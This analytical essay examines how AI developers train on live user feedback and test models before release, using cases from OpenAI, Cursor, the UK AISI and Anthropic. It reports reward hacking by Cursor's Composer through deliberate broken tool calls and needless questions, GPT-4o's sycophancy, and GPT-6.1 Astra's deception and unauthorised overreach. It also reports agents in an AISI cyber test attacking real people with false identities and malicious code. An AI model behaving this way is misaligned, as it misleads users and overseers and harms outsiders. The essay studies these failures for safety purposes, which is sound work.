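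OpenAI's most vocal users had complained right away. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. It is unclear why the A/B test had given no hint of this reaction. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use changes over time. For example, people may enjoy compliments at first but find them irritating after many repetitions. Most users may also have still liked the update, with most complaints coming from a minority who strongly disliked it.

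Reviewers might have caught the flattery during the A/B test, without waiting for complaints, by grading a random sample of replies from both versions.

The rollback only partly solved the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

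OpenAI also received warnings before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations at the time, but not for signs of psychological distress. Its later estimates of how many users have such signs therefore can't show what changed that spring.

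### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI committed to treating deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B test looked good. This addresses its earlier mistake. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its offline and live tests, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

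Another proposal was an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some new versions and comment on them before release. Volunteers know they are testing something and can explain what bothers them, which users can't do with a thumbs-down. But volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, and someone becoming dependent on the chatbot may have no complaints.

OpenAI also said that it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That measure could catch flattery that becomes annoying, but it would miss flattery that people continue to enjoy. GPT-5, released that August, was less validating and challenged delusional thinking more often, and some users complained that it was colder. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. A company that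 chose between versions by daily use could therefore reject a safer model for the same reason OpenAI chose HH.

### Cursor's code suggestions

Cursor has used live feedback more directly. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains the model on accepted and rejected suggestions.

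A simplified version of the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

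The training method, called a *policy gradient*, adjusts the model in the direction

E[r × ∇ log π(a|s)]

where s is the state of the user's code, a is the suggestion and r is the reward. Suggestions with a high reward become more likely and those with a low reward less so. The average must be over suggestions from the current model. After each update, the existing data come from the previous model and no longer fit the formula. Importance weights could correct for this, at the price of extra noise. Cursor instead releases the updated model to users and collects new data.

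Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so an average cycle covers at least 25 million of them. This is a lot of live exposure for newly trained versions, but a bad suggestion usually just distracts the programmer for a moment. The programmer sees the suggestion before it takes effect and can ignore it, a protection that users don't have when a chat assistant gives them bad medical advice.

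The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. As a hypothetical example, if programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the previous model, the new model would make 79 suggestions, of which they would accept about 30 and reject 49. That is 30% fewer unwanted suggestions than the 70 they rejected before.

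### A new coding agent every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can read files, run commands and make larger changes. Jackson and colleagues describe its training cycle, which takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and updates the model. Cursor then runs a set of offline tests and releases the new version if they show no significant regression.

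The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares one of these tests, CursorBench, with public benchmarks. The typical CursorBench request is 390 characters long and requires changes to 181 lines of code, while typical requests in the public tests are 1,185 to 3,055 characters long and require changes to 7 to 10 lines. The short requests are more like real ones because programmers often leave out details, although the tasks come from the company's own engineers, not its customers.

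In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The post doesn't give sample sizes or confidence intervals. If 10% of sessions had previously included a dissatisfied message, reliably detecting a 3.13% fall in that rate would take about 147,000 sessions per version. A popular product could collect that many, but perhaps not for every new version.

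A five-hour cycle allows almost five releases a day. If one in a hundred had a serious fault that the offline tests missed, users would encounter one about every three weeks. Rapid replacement limits how long an accidental fault lasts, but if the reward encourages a bad habit, the habit is likely to grow from one version to the next, because each version starts from the weights of the last.

The short cycle also favours outcomes that appear quickly. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a change that makes the code harder to maintain six months later can still earn a full reward. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but more informative as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result.

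Their main argument for live training is that simulators reproduce computers more accurately than they reproduce people, and studies of simulated customers support this. Cursor still uses simulation, however. It trained Composer 2 on simulated coding tasks, each in its own virtual machine. An internal service controls all internet access from these machines, and tools that need Cursor's servers use a separate copy of those servers. This lets the agent practise with realistic tools while limiting its effects on the outside world.

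### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The first was to deliberately make an invalid tool call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so the failure would not count against Composer.

Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1. On a task that the agent completes 20% of the time, a genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call has no penalty. Training makes genuine attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earned −1, a genuine attempt would again be the better choice.

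In the second case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits. Composer could not lose points for code it had not written, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged Composer from asking too many. Jackson and colleagues report that they noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward to stabilise the share of responses with edits, which would otherwise have fallen steeply.

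The post does not give the new formula, but a small penalty for each question would have this effect. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. The agent then does best by asking whenever its edit has less than a 50% chance of being good. If a question scores −0.4 instead, the agent should ask only when that chance is below 30%.

Tab's reward has the same structure, since showing nothing earns 0. This works as intended for Tab because a programmer who gets no suggestion can keep typing, whereas someone who asks Composer to fix a bug and gets a question instead still has the bug.

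### Which failures users expose

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores its data. But they argue that real users will object to the cheating, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report".

This is true of failures that users notice and dislike. If the agent claims to have fixed a program that still crashes, the programmer will probably complain or undo the edit, and either reaction can reduce the reward. Complaints also helped reveal GPT-4o's flattery, though only after OpenAI had released the model to everyone.

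The argument is much weaker for needless questions, one of Cursor's own examples. Cursor credits staff monitoring rather than user complaints. Asking needless questions could even have improved Cursor's reported figures. Suppose the agent receives 60 easy requests, where 90% of its edits last, and 40 risky ones, where half do. If it attempts them all, 74 of 100 edits last. If it asks questions instead of attempting the risky ones, 54 of 60 edits last. The persistence rate rises from 74% to 90%, but users get 20 fewer lasting edits. There is no evidence that Cursor's published gains arose this way, but a persistence rate should appear beside the number of tasks completed.

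Users also can't object to flaws they don't notice. An edit that works but has a hidden security flaw may stay in the code for months and count as a success. Similarly, simulated users in the study by Williams and colleagues rewarded a chatbot for falsely confirming a booking. When users like a fault, as those in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to, training on their feedback makes it worse.

Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. But a company testing whether its reward captures what users want can't assume that it does, so it needs a second measure that the training does not use.

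Researchers can sometimes detect cheating in simulation too. While training Composer 2 in simulated environments, Cursor's researchers noticed that it had started to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal instead of its other tools. They added rewards to correct such habits. In both simulated and live training, staff found problems by looking at behaviour as well as the score.

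### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026. On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not do so. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

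*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the limits of its authority and one of whether it accurately reported its actions. Live ratings could easily miss both faults, because a user may be pleased with an agent that completes a task by exceeding its permissions, and a false report can hide that it did so.

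The decision matches OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o update, that bad behaviour in tests would be enough to block a release. But it is only one decision, and because the model never reached the public, there are no live results to show whether blocking it prevented serious harm or the tests exaggerated the danger.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but objects that a private company should not make that decision. The objection has merit because OpenAI both sets the standard and loses money when a model fails it. The company could approve a similar model under greater commercial pressure, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the model or the standard had changed.

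### A test that reached real people

Testing before release protects the public only if the test can't affect them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute let the models use the internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse so that it could measure the most the models could do.

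AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases the outcome depended on people being alert.

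AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not broken out of the test environment. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task appear unsolvable within the intended limits. This error does not fully explain the behaviour, since agents also exceeded the limits in some runs with correct instructions.

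The activity began on July 25, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour, so most of the exposure came from slow detection, as it often does with faults in live products. AISI had no system for monitoring this test as it ran, so the alert came from general network security.

An instruction to leave real people alone might not have been enough. Järviniemi and colleagues later recreated the test in a simulator and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The institute is adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, and now requires a specific reason for allowing internet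 access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

A developer can also lose isolation by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. All four tests came from the same outside partner, so a single faulty set-up may have affected many runs. Developers should check the network connection before a test, because calling it a simulation or telling the model it is offline does not block network traffic.

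### What case reports cannot show

These accounts explain how particular failures happened, but they are poor evidence of how often the same process works. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the past year. If the April update was one of them, OpenAI withdrew one of the five. With so few updates, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run failure rate runs from 0.5% to 72%. The count also depends on someone noticing the fault, and GG stayed in use even though Altman considered it too flattering.

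Cursor reports two cases of cheating but not how many new versions it released, how many failed its offline tests or how many it had to withdraw. Two cases would suggest a risky process if Cursor released 20 versions, but might suggest a good one if it released 2,000. The count also excludes any cheating that Cursor has not found.

AISI reported that Mythos 5 exceeded the limits in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35%, but they were not, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The runs also involved a difficult task with the safeguards off, so the 21% rate does not predict how often the model would exceed its limits for ordinary customers.

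An incident rate can also be misleadingly low if it counts runs in which the model could not reach real systems. After finding its four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. That is a rate of about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts may come from models that had no internet access and so could not have caused such an incident. The search may also have missed cases. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked the set that contained the fourth incident.

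The accounts are also weak evidence about causes. OpenAI attributed the flattery to several changes and called this an early assessment, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff found the main cause was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without the thumbs signal and compare how much they flatter when talking to simulated users or continuing old conversations. This would not expose any users to the models, but OpenAI's published accounts include no such comparison.

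Companies also choose what to describe. Cursor's posts promote its product. OpenAI published its long explanation after a public failure, and might never have described a similar fault that users had not noticed. It wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the *Times* that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. These statements could both be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. But in the employees' account, staff had identified the problem before the release, whereas OpenAI described only a vague feeling among testers that something was off.
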